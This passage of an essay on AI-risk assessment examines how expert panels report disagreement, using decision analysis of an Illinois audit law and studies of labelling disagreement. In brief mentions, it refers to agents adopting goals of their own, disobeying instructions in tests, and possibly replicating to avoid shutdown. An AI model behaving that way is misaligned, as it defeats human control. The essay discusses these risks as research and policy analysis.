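Their last main objection is that the panel relies on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, even though it warns that developers largely design the safety tests for their own systems. Its box on cyberattacks, for example, describes how new models found a 27-year-old flaw in one operating system and many others elsewhere. The sources it cites are Anthropic, which made the best known of these models, and Mozilla, which used it. The facts may well be right, since outsiders can inspect a software flaw once it is published, but the panel doesn't explain how it took the source of these claims into account.

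The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face attack, in September. The brief meets some of these objections. It defines loss of control, which the July passage did not. According to the press release, the panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. The release offers two readings of the attack. One is that people neglected basic cybersecurity, and the other, which it calls graver, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The release doesn't say whether any of the panel's 40 members prefer the first reading. Oweke points out that briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

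### Four roles for a scientist

A panel can also mislead policymakers by presenting its preferences as findings. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. analyses this problem and distinguishes four roles for scientists in policy. Suppose a minister has to decide whether AI agents may help run the power grid.

- A *pure scientist* publishes research on how agents behave and takes no interest in the minister's decision.
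- A *science arbiter* answers the minister's factual questions, such as how often agents disobeyed instructions in tests, but recommends nothing.
- An *issue advocate* argues for one course of action, such as a ban.
- An *honest broker of policy alternatives* sets out several courses, such as a ban, a licence or compulsory insurance, and explains what each would probably achieve and cost.

The suitable role for scientists depends on the kind of disagreement. Pielke compares people deciding what to do about an approaching tornado with people debating abortion. Everyone wants to survive the tornado, so a science arbiter can largely settle the matter by providing information about its path. Such information can't settle the abortion debate because people disagree about values. In that debate, scientists can openly take a side or help others see their options.

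Pielke objects to *stealth issue advocacy*, in which scientists claim to report only the science while advancing a policy they prefer. This hides the value judgment from people who might reject it and gives opponents a reason to attack the science. He has no objection to open advocacy. A rough test of whether a statement rests on values as well as evidence is whether someone could accept all the evidence and still reject the statement. If so, the authors should say which values it rests on.

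### Applying the test

Choosing topics always involves values, because no evidence can show that loss of control deserves more pages than privacy. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their second edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, because they think rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. Since they state this reason, a reader who cares more about well-documented harms can see the choice and object to it. The UN panel's word "pressing" provides no comparable reason for such a reader to dispute.

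The panel writes that "rapid and coordinated international action on shared standards could mitigate risks" by preventing a race to the bottom. Taken literally, this is a claim about cause and effect, hedged with "could". But the panel makes it in the main takeaway of a chapter without mentioning alternatives or possible drawbacks. A government could accept every finding in that chapter and still prefer to write its own rules first, in case the shared standards turn out to be bad. The panel also admits that evidence on whether governance instruments work "remains thin". The sentence is therefore closer to advocacy than to brokering, though only mildly so.

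In another chapter, the UN panel makes a clearer recommendation, writing that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the design of the systems that spread it. This is a recommendation because it ranks policies by urgency and calls one "required", despite the panel's mandate not to prescribe policy. Elsewhere the panel acts more like an honest broker, as in a table comparing closed and open AI models by how much control each gives to users and how well developers can prevent misuse.

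The UN's leadership may encourage the panel to slide from findings into advice. In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres told the panel's first meeting that its work was scientific but would also help decision-makers move "from shared facts to workable solutions". This leaves out a step, because people who agree on the facts can still want different things.

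Both co-chairs also campaign on AI. Bengio signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. In 2025 Ressa presented an appeal at the UN for international "red lines" on AI, which Bengio also signed. When they speak for the panel, it is hard to separate their roles as co-chairs and campaigners. In the United Nations (2026) press release for the preliminary report, Ressa says that the risks "are too high", which is a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Bengio says that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. His statement is true at almost any probability of such harm above zero, so it supports action mainly for people who think developers should have to prove safety.

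Bengio's advocacy matters more in the safety report, where he has final responsibility, than on the 40-member UN panel. There is some evidence that it didn't dictate the report's content, since the February edition concludes that current systems can't yet cause a loss of control and includes the views of experts who dismiss the worst scenarios. Four of the UN panel's members work mainly for large US technology companies and may have opposing interests. Tucker and colleagues recommend detailed public declarations of interest and rules on when a member must step aside. Those declarations should probably cover public campaigning as well as financial interests.

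### Can anyone be a neutral broker?

Some critics think the honest broker is an illusion. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk already reflects political assumptions. In his view, the UN treats the worldwide spread of AI as inevitable and asks only how more countries can take part. A broker who shared that assumption could list ten options for adopting AI and omit the option of not adopting it. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientific advisers to US regulators, Sheila Jasanoff found more generally that advisers and officials negotiate where science ends and policy begins.

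Pielke's best reply is that no individual has to be neutral. He thinks a committee of people with different views can often do the job better than one person, because each will notice options that the others forget. The UN panel's membership is suitable for this, but it helps readers only if the members' different views appear in the text.

Daniel Sarewitz raised a different doubt in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004). He argued that complicated problems produce so much legitimate research that each side can find sound studies to support what it already wants. More research, in his view, then prolongs the dispute and lets politicians avoid talking about values. Studies of AI and jobs could be used in this way, with a union citing the losses among young Americans, an employers' federation citing the figures for total employment, and both quoting good research. Sarewitz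 wanted politicians to settle the value dispute first and then ask scientists how to reach the chosen goal.

Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired an IPCC working group, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch doubt that goals can be settled before the means are assessed. In *Cartography of Pathways* (2015) they argue that people revise their goals when they learn what achieving them would involve. A parliament that promises to protect every job, for example, might change its mind when it learns how much that would cost. They propose that assessors act as mapmakers, working out several policy paths, each with its goals, side effects and underlying values. The public would debate the map, and the assessors would then revise it.

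Bengio and colleagues already provide some of the material for a map on jobs. The middle column below is invented.

| Path | Who might prefer it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the deployment of AI so that workers can adapt | People who put job security above growth | How much growth it would cost |
| Steer developers towards AI that creates new tasks for people | People who value work itself, not only income | Whether anyone can tell in advance which systems will do so |
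| Let companies automate and retrain those who lose their jobs | People who put growth first but want to help the losers | Whether retraining works, since studies show mixed results |

Such a map does more than a labelled report because it connects each value to a decision. But it takes much more work, and whoever draws it still decides which paths to include. It may leave out paths that nobody on the panel thought of or that the panel's funders would dislike.

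### The case for a consensus text

There are good reasons to publish only what everyone can accept. Governments that distrust each other can negotiate more easily from one agreed text than from 40 opinions, and a finding is more credible when people are known to disagree but none of them objects to it. A reluctant government can also quote a published minority view. If 39 members accept a finding and one rejects it, people who summarize it carelessly will report that "experts disagree". Tobacco companies exploited this effect for decades.

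A text that everyone can accept may leave out what policymakers most need to know. *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), by Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues, criticised the IPCC's 2007 projections of sea-level rise. IPCC scientists could not agree on how fast the ice sheets might slide into the sea, so the headline numbers left out most of this effect. Officials who planned coastal defences from those numbers could easily have taken the omission to mean that seas would rise less. A consensus text on AI could mislead in the same way if members who fear a sudden acceleration and members who expect a plateau agreed to mention neither.

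A panel can have both consensus and labels, because its members can agree on a description of their disagreement. Bengio and colleagues did something like this for loss of control. They wrote a sentence on where experts differ that someone who expects human extinction and someone who thinks the idea absurd could both sign. Adding the number of members on each side would also deal with the problem of the lone dissenter, since readers could tell a split of 39 to one from a split of 22 to 18.

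## Which disagreements would change a decision

When experts split 22 to 18, the split may have no bearing on how a legislature should vote. A disagreement is *decision-relevant* if resolving it would change which choice is best. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance or a chance above 90% of destroying civilisation. Soares adds that if experts disagreed like that about a bridge, it would close immediately. The disagreement between an engineer who puts the chance of collapse at 2% and one who puts it at 90% isn't decision-relevant, because both would close the bridge.

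### An audit law in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the third US state with a law on the most advanced AI models and the first to require independent audits of their developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. MeriTalk reports that the bill, SB 315, passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5.

From 2028, developers of such models must hire an outside auditor every year if their annual revenue is more than $500 million. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer has to publish the auditor's report within 30 days, though it may redact trade secrets and some other details. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

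Audits under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor's office calls "safety audits", check only whether the developer meets the Act's requirements. One requirement is that the developer follow its own published framework for managing catastrophic risk. The developer sets the thresholds in that framework, so a company with lax thresholds could pass.

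### The break-even probability

Let *C* be the cost of the audits, *L* the loss from a catastrophe, *r* the share of the risk that the audits remove, and *p* the probability of catastrophe without them. The audits prevent an expected loss of *p* × *r* × *L*, so they are worth their cost when

*p* > *C* / (*L* × *r*).

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*. (The similar formula for weapons uplift gave a threshold for accepting a finding, and assumed that safeguards work completely.)

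Suppose a catastrophe would cost 10,000 times as much as the audits, and the audits would remove 5% of the risk. The audits then break even if the probability of catastrophe is 1 / (10,000 × 0.05), or 0.2%. After eight weeks of argument, the concerned forecasters put that probability at 20% and the sceptical forecasters put it at 0.12%. An expert at 20% would expect the audits to prevent losses worth 100 times their cost, while an expert at 0.12% would expect only 0.6 times their cost and would vote against them.

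If a catastrophe costs 100,000 instead, the break-even probability falls to 0.02%. The sceptic now expects the audits to prevent a loss of 6, so both experts vote for them. They disagree about the probability as much as before, but the disagreement no longer affects how they vote on this law.

If the audits cost $100 million in total, the two losses are $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Even the larger loss is less than a tenth of what the world produces in a year, and the forecasters were estimating the chance of human extinction or a near-permanent collapse. Many people would therefore put the loss much higher, which would lower the break-even probability further.

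If the possible loss is very large, almost any measure that reduces the risk is worth taking under the formula, so the important dispute is whether the measure does reduce it. One expert may think that audits remove 5% of the risk, and another that they add 5% because a clean report makes officials less watchful. These experts will make different choices however large the loss is.

### What an answer is worth

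The legislature could also postpone the vote and pay for research. The *expected value of perfect information* is the most that this could be worth. It is the average gain from learning the truth before choosing, compared with making the best choice on present beliefs. (The score for cruxes measured how far an answer would move an estimate. This one measures how much an answer would improve a decision.)

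In the first case, where the loss is 10,000, suppose we could know for certain whether a catastrophe would happen without audits. If it would, the audits bring an expected gain of 500 − 1 = 499. If it would not, the best choice is to skip them, for a gain of 0.

The concerned expert would choose audits today and expects to gain 100 − 1 = 99. With the oracle, he would expect to gain 20% × 499 = 99.8. Its answer is worth 0.8 to him because it removes his 80% chance of losing 1 on unnecessary audits. The sceptic would reject the audits today and gain 0. With the oracle, she would expect to gain 0.12% × 499, or about 0.6.

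So neither expert should pay as much as the audits cost to find out who is right. In this example, the answer is never worth more than 1, whatever probability an expert assigns, because the expert could buy the audits for 1 instead.

People learn much less from real research than they would from an oracle. One crux is whether testers will find that AI systems can replicate and avoid shutdown. The concerned group's median risk stays far above 0.2% either way, so for this law the answer is worth nothing to that group. The sceptics saw a 1% chance of such a finding, which would raise their median to 1% and make the audits worth a net gain of 4, so the answer is worth about 1% × 4 = 0.04 to them. The same finding could be worth far more to a government considering a ban.

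Unlike either expert, legislators usually can't tell which estimate to believe. If they weigh the two by how much they trust each expert, the average exceeds 0.2% unless they are more than 99.6% sure that the sceptic is right. This favours the audits even in the first case. But anyone who names a high enough number can dominate the average, so legislators need some reason to take the 20% seriously.

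### Which input is in dispute

An assessor can work out how far each input would have to move to change each expert's vote. The table shows the results for the first case, changing one input at a time.

| Input | Assumed value | The concerned expert would reject audits if it were | The sceptic would accept audits if it were | Mostly a matter of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the audits | 1 | above 100 | below 0.6 | Data, once the first audits have taken place |
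| Probability of catastrophe | 20% or 0.12% | below 0.2% | above 0.2% | Extrapolation |
| Share of risk removed | 5% | below 0.05% | above 8.3% | Extrapolation |
| Loss | 10,000 | below 100 | above 16,700 | Extrapolation (how many people die) and values (how much that counts) |

The concerned expert's vote is very secure, but a change of less than a factor of two in any input would reverse the sceptic's. Showing that audits work may persuade the sceptic more easily than arguing about extinction. Researchers could start by studying what audits have achieved in other industries.

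The share of risk that the Illinois law removes should include only the reduction that wouldn't happen without it. CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal* reports that leading AI companies joined a voluntary White House accord in September that also provides for independent audits. If the companies keep that promise, the law adds less to their costs but also removes less risk.

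A value disagreement can decide the vote even when people agree on every probability. Suppose two legislators both accept the sceptic's estimate of 0.12%. One counts only the people alive at the time and puts the loss at 10,000. The other also counts the generations who would never be born and puts it at 100,000. The first calculates a benefit of 0.6 and votes no, the second calculates 6 and votes yes, and research on AI can't resolve their disagreement.

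The decision can also depend on how disaster is defined. SB 315, like the California and New York laws, sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while the 20% and 0.12% estimates are for a far worse disaster. The sceptic might see a 10% chance of a smaller disaster with a loss of 300. If audits also remove 5% of that risk, they prevent a further expected loss of 1.5, which is enough for her to vote yes. A report that quoted only her 0.12% estimate would have wrongly implied that she would vote no.

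### Deciding without a single probability

All of this assumes that experts can give a meaningful probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a CSET brief, Lohn (2026) argues that a single figure mixes chance with ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those three sides, they might put the probability of a star at 1/3. But they know of only one star among six sides, so their *Belief*, the strength of the evidence for a star, is 1/6. Its *Plausibility*, the share not ruled out by the evidence against a star, is 4/6.

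Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Both answers are shares of 100%, and the remainder is ignorance. Lohn converts these back to a probability by dividing the evidence for by the total evidence for and against.

He applies this to the forecasters' estimates of 25% and 0.1% from the start of their project. The table shows one set of answers that would produce those figures.

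| | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |

Nobody asked the forecasters these questions, so Lohn claims only that such answers are possible. If those answers were right, the two groups would agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much they don't know.

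The brief doesn't include a rule for turning these numbers into a decision, but we can compare them with the first break-even probability, 0.2%. For both groups, Belief is below it and Plausibility is far above it. A legislator who acts only on positive evidence would therefore reject the audits, and one who acts on anything the evidence leaves open would require them, whichever group advises them. The vote depends on how cautious the legislator wants to be, which is a question of values. If the loss is 100,000, even Belief exceeds the break-even probability, so both legislators would require audits.

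Plausibility can't be the only guide, though. Someone who knows nothing about a danger has no evidence against it and must call it 100% plausible, so a legislator who relied on Plausibility alone would have to act on every danger that nobody has studied.

Combining several experts' judgments is harder. Suppose two independent experts assign weights of 15% and 20% to catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they assign the rest to no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 3% (0.15 × 0.20) and on no catastrophe with 68%, and the other 29% is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 4.2%. Lohn admits that such varied results from different techniques are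 an important shortcoming. He also expects people to find the strength of evidence as hard to judge as a probability.

### Agreeing on a measure but not on the reasons

People may also support the same measure for different reasons without settling which reason is right. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an *incompletely theorized agreement* in a 1995 article of that name. For example, people may agree to protect an endangered species although one thinks humans owe it to nature, another worries about the ecosystem and a third hopes for new medicines. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They proposed that researchers who worry about present harms and those who worry about the distant future work together on selected policies while keeping their separate views.

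In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" (28 July 2026), for example, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back international work on technical and regulatory tools for controlling how fast automated AI development advances. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they warned that AI research might soon become automated and outrun human control, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone.

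GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the first day, along with the 70 comments that some of them had left. The comments show how differently they think:

| Signatory | Comment | Possible dispute with other signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Gao, OpenAI | Survival requires a coordinated slowdown | Extrapolation |
| Jeremy Hadfield, Anthropic | The pace isn't dangerous yet, but the option is important | Extrapolation |
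| Danny Sawyer, Google | Careless pacing could do more harm than good | Extrapolation |
| Dylan Moore, OpenAI | The United States should keep its edge in AI | Value |
| Grace Atwood, Anthropic | "Slow down" means moving effort into safety research, not doing less research | Conceptual |

The arithmetic of the audits helps explain why they could all sign. Suppose a slowdown costs 100 and removes half the risk of a loss of 10,000, and the tools that make it possible cost 1. The break-even probability for a slowdown is 100 / (10,000 × 0.5), or 2%. The concerned expert, at 20%, wants the tools to use at once. The sceptic, at 0.12%, would not slow down today. But if clear warning signs would reveal a coming catastrophe in time, she could use the tools then, and having that option is worth 0.12% × (5,000 − 100), or about 5.9. Even if warnings came in only one case in five, the tools would be worth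 slightly more than they cost.

thezvi thinks the wording was important too. The letter separates preparing to act from acting, and it doesn't spell out the worst dangers, so people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk. Soares objects that "address emerging risks" could refer to models that hack companies today or to machines that replace humanity. thezvi agrees that the phrase is "maximally ambiguous on purpose", but considers this the right choice.

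### When somebody has to set the scope

The main objection to such agreements is that they can end as soon as somebody has to fill in the details. In the example, both experts want the tools, but if the government then asks whether to use them, one says yes and the other no, which is the dispute the letter allowed them to avoid. One signatory, Lauren Deason of Meta, wrote that "much more clarity" was needed on what the ability to pace AI development means.

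On 3 September the sponsors of the Illinois, New York and California laws called on AI companies to set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework immediately, with independent verification. Their statement, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), calls for the companies to work together until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for more capable systems. To agree to that, the letter's signatories would have to decide how to measure both kinds of progress and which countries must take part. Moore opposes slowing down while competitors continue. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, by contrast, would like companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports.

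There is a similar dispute about audits in Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including third-party auditing. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, now proposes to let state laws stand if they protect people more than the federal law does. Someone would then have to judge which law protects people more, and people who support audits for different reasons may disagree.

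Defenders can reply that a limited agreement is still useful. The tools for verifying a slowdown would take time to build, and work on them can start before anyone agrees on when to use them. By the time that question comes up, there may be more evidence about the danger. Sawyer signed for roughly this reason, since he would rather have a researched and planned method than one improvised in a crisis.

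SB 315 also shows that legislators can agree on a law that contains exact numbers. Nearly all of them accepted it, although it specifies how much computing power, how much revenue and how many deaths make it apply. However, they took much of the wording from California and New York, and they left each developer to set its own risk thresholds, so nobody had to settle how much risk is acceptable for the law to pass.

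The reply therefore supports the letter's request better than it supports a slowdown. The signatures are good evidence that people with different forecasts can support preparation, but they don't show how many signatories would support using the tools. The organisers could find out by asking each signatory what evidence would make them want to slow down and which countries would have to join first. Some people might refuse to sign a letter with those questions attached, but a government would learn which disagreements it has to resolve before the tools are ready.

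## Does naming the kind of disagreement help readers?

Officials can act on such answers only if they understand them, and so far the argument that labels help has relied on a hypothetical minister. A researcher could test it on real readers by giving some people a labelled report and others an unlabelled report on the same dispute. If labels work, readers of the labelled report should understand the dispute better, for example by saying correctly whether more data could settle it, and should trust the source no less. They should also make choices that better fit their own aims. Suppose most experts oppose a project and put the chance of some accident at 3%. An official who would accept a 5% chance has no reason to oppose the project just because they do.

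### What readers assume when nobody explains

When a report doesn't separate the kinds of disagreement, readers have to guess why the experts disagree. *Public perceptions of expert disagreement* (Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) studied such guesses in an online survey of 342 US adults. Each person rated seven of 56 forecasts, which covered seven subjects, including health, terrorism and the economy. They judged how often experts disagree about each forecast, how complex and random the events are, and how knowledgeable, competent, biased and open about uncertainty the experts are.

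Dieckmann and colleagues looked for the survey ratings that best predicted how much disagreement people saw. The survey didn't ask people directly why experts disagree. When an earlier survey did, 55% chose every explanation offered.

| Group | Best predictors of perceived disagreement | Variation between forecasts explained |
|---|---|---|
| Higher scores on reasoning tests | Complexity, randomness, biased experts | 46% |
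| Lower scores on reasoning tests | Less competent experts | 11% |
| Say they know at least something about the subject | Biased experts | 25% |
| Say they know little | Less competent experts | 20% |

People who knew more about a subject, or believed they did, tended to be more suspicious of the experts' motives but no more likely to appreciate how hard forecasting is. This evidence is indirect, because people may think experts disagree because they are incompetent, or think them incompetent because they disagree, and the ratings don't distinguish the two. Perceived competence also left most of the variation unexplained in the group with lower test scores. But other studies point the same way. Johnson (2023) summarises several, very roughly, as finding that people often blame disagreement on self-interest or incompetence, and less often on the complexity of the world.

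A report that doesn't say what kind of disagreement it describes is therefore probably not neutral, since some readers will blame the disagreement on faults in the experts. The survey had no rating for disputes about definitions, and it counted the influence of an expert's "ideology and beliefs" as bias, so it can't show whether people would recognise a conceptual or value disagreement if somebody pointed one out.

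### Ten causes and one experiment

Deroover and colleagues wrote their list of ten causes for health and nutrition but expect it to apply to other subjects. Only some of the causes match the four kinds of disagreement.

| Cause of disagreement | Example or meaning | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | One expert uses a poor method | None |
| Motivation | Financial interests, or values and worldview | None for interests, value for the rest |
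| Type of evidence | A single case against a review of many studies | Empirical |
| Availability of evidence | One expert can't get at the data | Empirical |
| Input ambiguity | Whether studies of alcohol in general count for wine | Conceptual, partly empirical |
| Outcome ambiguity | What counts as "health" | Conceptual |
| Expert pertinence | Whose field is relevant to the question | None |
| Human judgement | How to frame a problem and combine information | Several |
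| Inherent uncertainty | Chance in future events | Extrapolation |
| Tentative knowledge | Later research overturns earlier findings | Empirical |

Deroover and colleagues asked six experts which causes people would find hardest to understand. The experts most often named outcome ambiguity, type of evidence and inherent uncertainty. If they are right, a report that labels a disagreement "conceptual" may also need to explain what that means.

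Deroover (2023), in *Understanding How People Integrate Conflicting Health Information*, tested the list on 150 marketing students in Australia. She randomly assigned them to three groups. One group read seven conflicting texts on wine and health, learned the ten causes and practised finding them in the texts. Another read the same texts without guidance, and the third received neither the wine texts nor the guidance. Everyone then read conflicting texts about multivitamins and wrote a recommendation for a friend, which Deroover scored on several features.

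| In the recommendation, the student | Causes and exercises | Wine texts only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighed the evidence for each side | 60.5% | 30.8% | 30.0% |
| Treated both sides as right | 16.3% | 28.8% | 38.0% |
| Treated one side as right | 23.3% | 40.4% | 32.0% |

Twice as many students weighed the evidence after learning the causes, a statistically significant difference between the groups (*P* = 0.011). But Deroover compared six features, and the other five showed no significant difference. A simple correction for six comparisons multiplies the *P* value by six, giving 0.066, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The groups' overall scores were almost the same, and their answers to questionnaires about the nature of knowledge and why scientists disagree didn't differ significantly. Fatigue may have hidden some benefit, since the guided session was planned to take 45 minutes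 and the shortest one 20, and the guided students spent less time on the multivitamin task.

The result is encouraging but weak. It doesn't quite concern labelled reports, because the students learned to look for causes themselves and nobody told them which causes lay behind the conflict over multivitamins. They received the list and the exercises together, so the exercises alone might have produced the effect. Deroover didn't measure whether the students trusted the sources.

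### Disagreement and trust

There is more research on how presenting uncertainty affects trust, which is a different question from whether naming the kind of disagreement helps readers. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) compared 48 experiments on four ways of presenting uncertainty: as a gap in knowledge, as a range of error or a probability, as a normal feature of all science, or as disagreement among scientists. Most of the harmful effects, such as lower credibility, came from experiments that presented disagreement, and presenting disagreement never had a positive effect. Ranges and probabilities had either positive effects or no effect.

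A later meta-analysis suggests that the effects are small. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that communicating disagreement lowered ratings by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a typical reader from the middle of the ratings to about the 45th percentile. Admitting incomplete knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations.

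These findings could support labels or count against them. An assessor who identifies an extrapolation disagreement can often present it as a range of forecasts, and ranges did no harm in the experiments that Gustafson and Rice reviewed. Guo and colleagues are less reassuring, since they report a small benefit from admitting incomplete knowledge and contrast it with the effects of both ranges and disagreement. A labelled report also says more about the disagreement, which may draw attention to what lowers trust. A fall in trust can be justified, though. If experts are divided, readers should be less confident in the finding, but they have no reason to think less of the people who reported the division.

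A limited search found no experiment, on AI or any other subject, that compared a report labelling each disagreement by kind with one that did not. It also found none that tested either kind of report on officials or legislators. Such studies may exist, but until they are found, the claim that labels help policymakers rests on argument and on the behaviour of students and members of the public.

### Objections to labels

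Assessors will sometimes choose the wrong label, as language models seem to have done with some of the podcast guests' arguments. A wrong label can do more harm than no label, because a minister who reads "empirical disagreement" may pay for a study that cannot settle the dispute. Assessors can guard against this by asking the experts on each side whether they accept the label and what finding would change their minds. If one expert calls the dispute empirical and the other calls it a matter of values, the assessor can report both answers so that the minister knows new data might persuade only one of them.

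Someone who dislikes a warning about AI could also use a label to dismiss it as "only a value judgment". One expert interviewed by Deroover and colleagues said that attributing a disagreement to motivation could be a "direct strategy to dismiss this point". Many readers may not notice the difference between having values and having something to gain. The questionnaire Deroover used combines the two into a single cause of disagreement, because lay people's answers in earlier research hadn't separated them. Some readers could therefore take "value disagreement" to mean that an expert is biased.

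Stating the values on both sides is probably the best way to keep readers from dismissing a warning because it rests on a value judgment. For example, "The six consider a 3% chance too high, and the four consider it acceptable" shows that the four have made a value judgment too, so a reader who dismisses the warning for that reason would also have to dismiss the reassurance. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers see it this way. If they don't, labelling the disagreement could be worse than leaving it unlabelled.

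Labels take up space in documents that busy people seldom read to the end. The labelled report on the invented panel of ten experts has about 140 words, seven times as many as the undifferentiated one. But a shorter version is possible:

> Six of the ten experts consulted think loss of control over AI is likely by 2035. Of the four who do not, one disputes the evidence, one the definition and one the forecast, while the fourth disagrees about how much risk is acceptable.

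That is about twice the length of the undifferentiated report. It omits the useful detail that two experts who voted differently both put the chance at 3%, but this could go in the body of the assessment. Assessors can also leave out disagreements that wouldn't change any decision. Labelling may improve an assessment even if readers skip the labels, as Petersen thought the uncertainty guidance had done at the Dutch environmental agency.

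Many real disputes are mixed, so a single label will often be wrong. Assessors can use several, but attaching all four to every dispute would not help readers tell disputes apart. A workable rule would be to use a label only if settling that point would change at least one expert's verdict. For example, if an economist would expect slow progress under any definition of "loss of control", the definition doesn't need a label in her case. Some disputes will still be unclear, and the assessor should say so.

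Deroover and colleagues raised the further worry that explaining disagreements makes people cynical about science. Their experiment is slightly reassuring. Students who had learned the causes of disagreements were the least likely to treat both sides as right, although the questionnaires showed no reliable change in their general beliefs about knowledge.

### A trial with policy staff

A fairly cheap trial could test labels on the people who would use them. About 200 staff from ministries and parliamentary offices would read one invented finding, and a computer would decide at random which version each of them saw. Both versions would begin in the same way:

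> Ten experts considered compulsory audits for developers of the most advanced AI models. All put the chance of a damaging loss of control by 2035 at between 2% and 4%, and expect audits to halve it. Six favour the audits and four oppose them.

The labelled version would continue, "They disagree about how much risk is acceptable, not about the evidence (value disagreement)." The unlabelled version would instead have a sentence of similar length about where the experts work. Both groups would then have the same forecasts and about the same amount to read, so neither the forecasts nor the length could explain a difference in the results.

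A week earlier, each participant would have stated how likely such an event would have to be before they would require audits that halve its chance. The researchers could then score choices without deciding whether audits are a good idea. Somebody who answered 1% should support the audits after reading the finding, and somebody who answered 10% should oppose them, whatever most experts prefer. The researchers would leave participants who answered between 2% and 4% out of this comparison, because those answers fall within the experts' range.

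| Outcome | Question | Result in favour of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | What would settle the experts' split: more data, an agreed definition, time, or a decision about acceptable risk? | More readers choose the decision about acceptable risk |
| Trust | How far do you trust the people who wrote this? | No meaningful fall |
| Choice | Would you support the audits, oppose them or order more research? | More choices match the earlier answer |

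Participants should answer the trust question separately from a question about their confidence in the finding. Those who order more research should also say why, because ordering it makes sense if they doubt all ten forecasts, but not if they expect it to end this particular split.

The researchers should publish the questions and the scoring before the trial starts, because otherwise they would have many measures to choose from afterwards. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) reviewed 58 studies and found 68 measures of uncertainty. The researchers should also state how large a fall in trust would count against labels.

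A trial with 100 people in each group would be enough to detect a large gain in understanding. If 40% of one group and 60% of the other answered correctly, it would have about an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. The trial would be much too small to detect a small effect on trust. Even if the two groups gave the same average trust rating, the margin of error would be about 0.28 standard deviations, more than twice the effect that Guo and colleagues found for disagreement. Detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations would take about 2,200 people. Few governments could spare that many staff, but researchers could ask the public about trust instead. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, recruited 2,247 Americans for an experiment on ways of describing uncertainty.

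A trial that used one finding would test only one label, so it would need to be repeated with a dispute of each of the other kinds. With more participants, a third group could read the labelled version with the bracketed words "value disagreement" removed. If that group did as well as the group that saw the label, assessors could drop the terminology and use ordinary words to explain why experts disagree.
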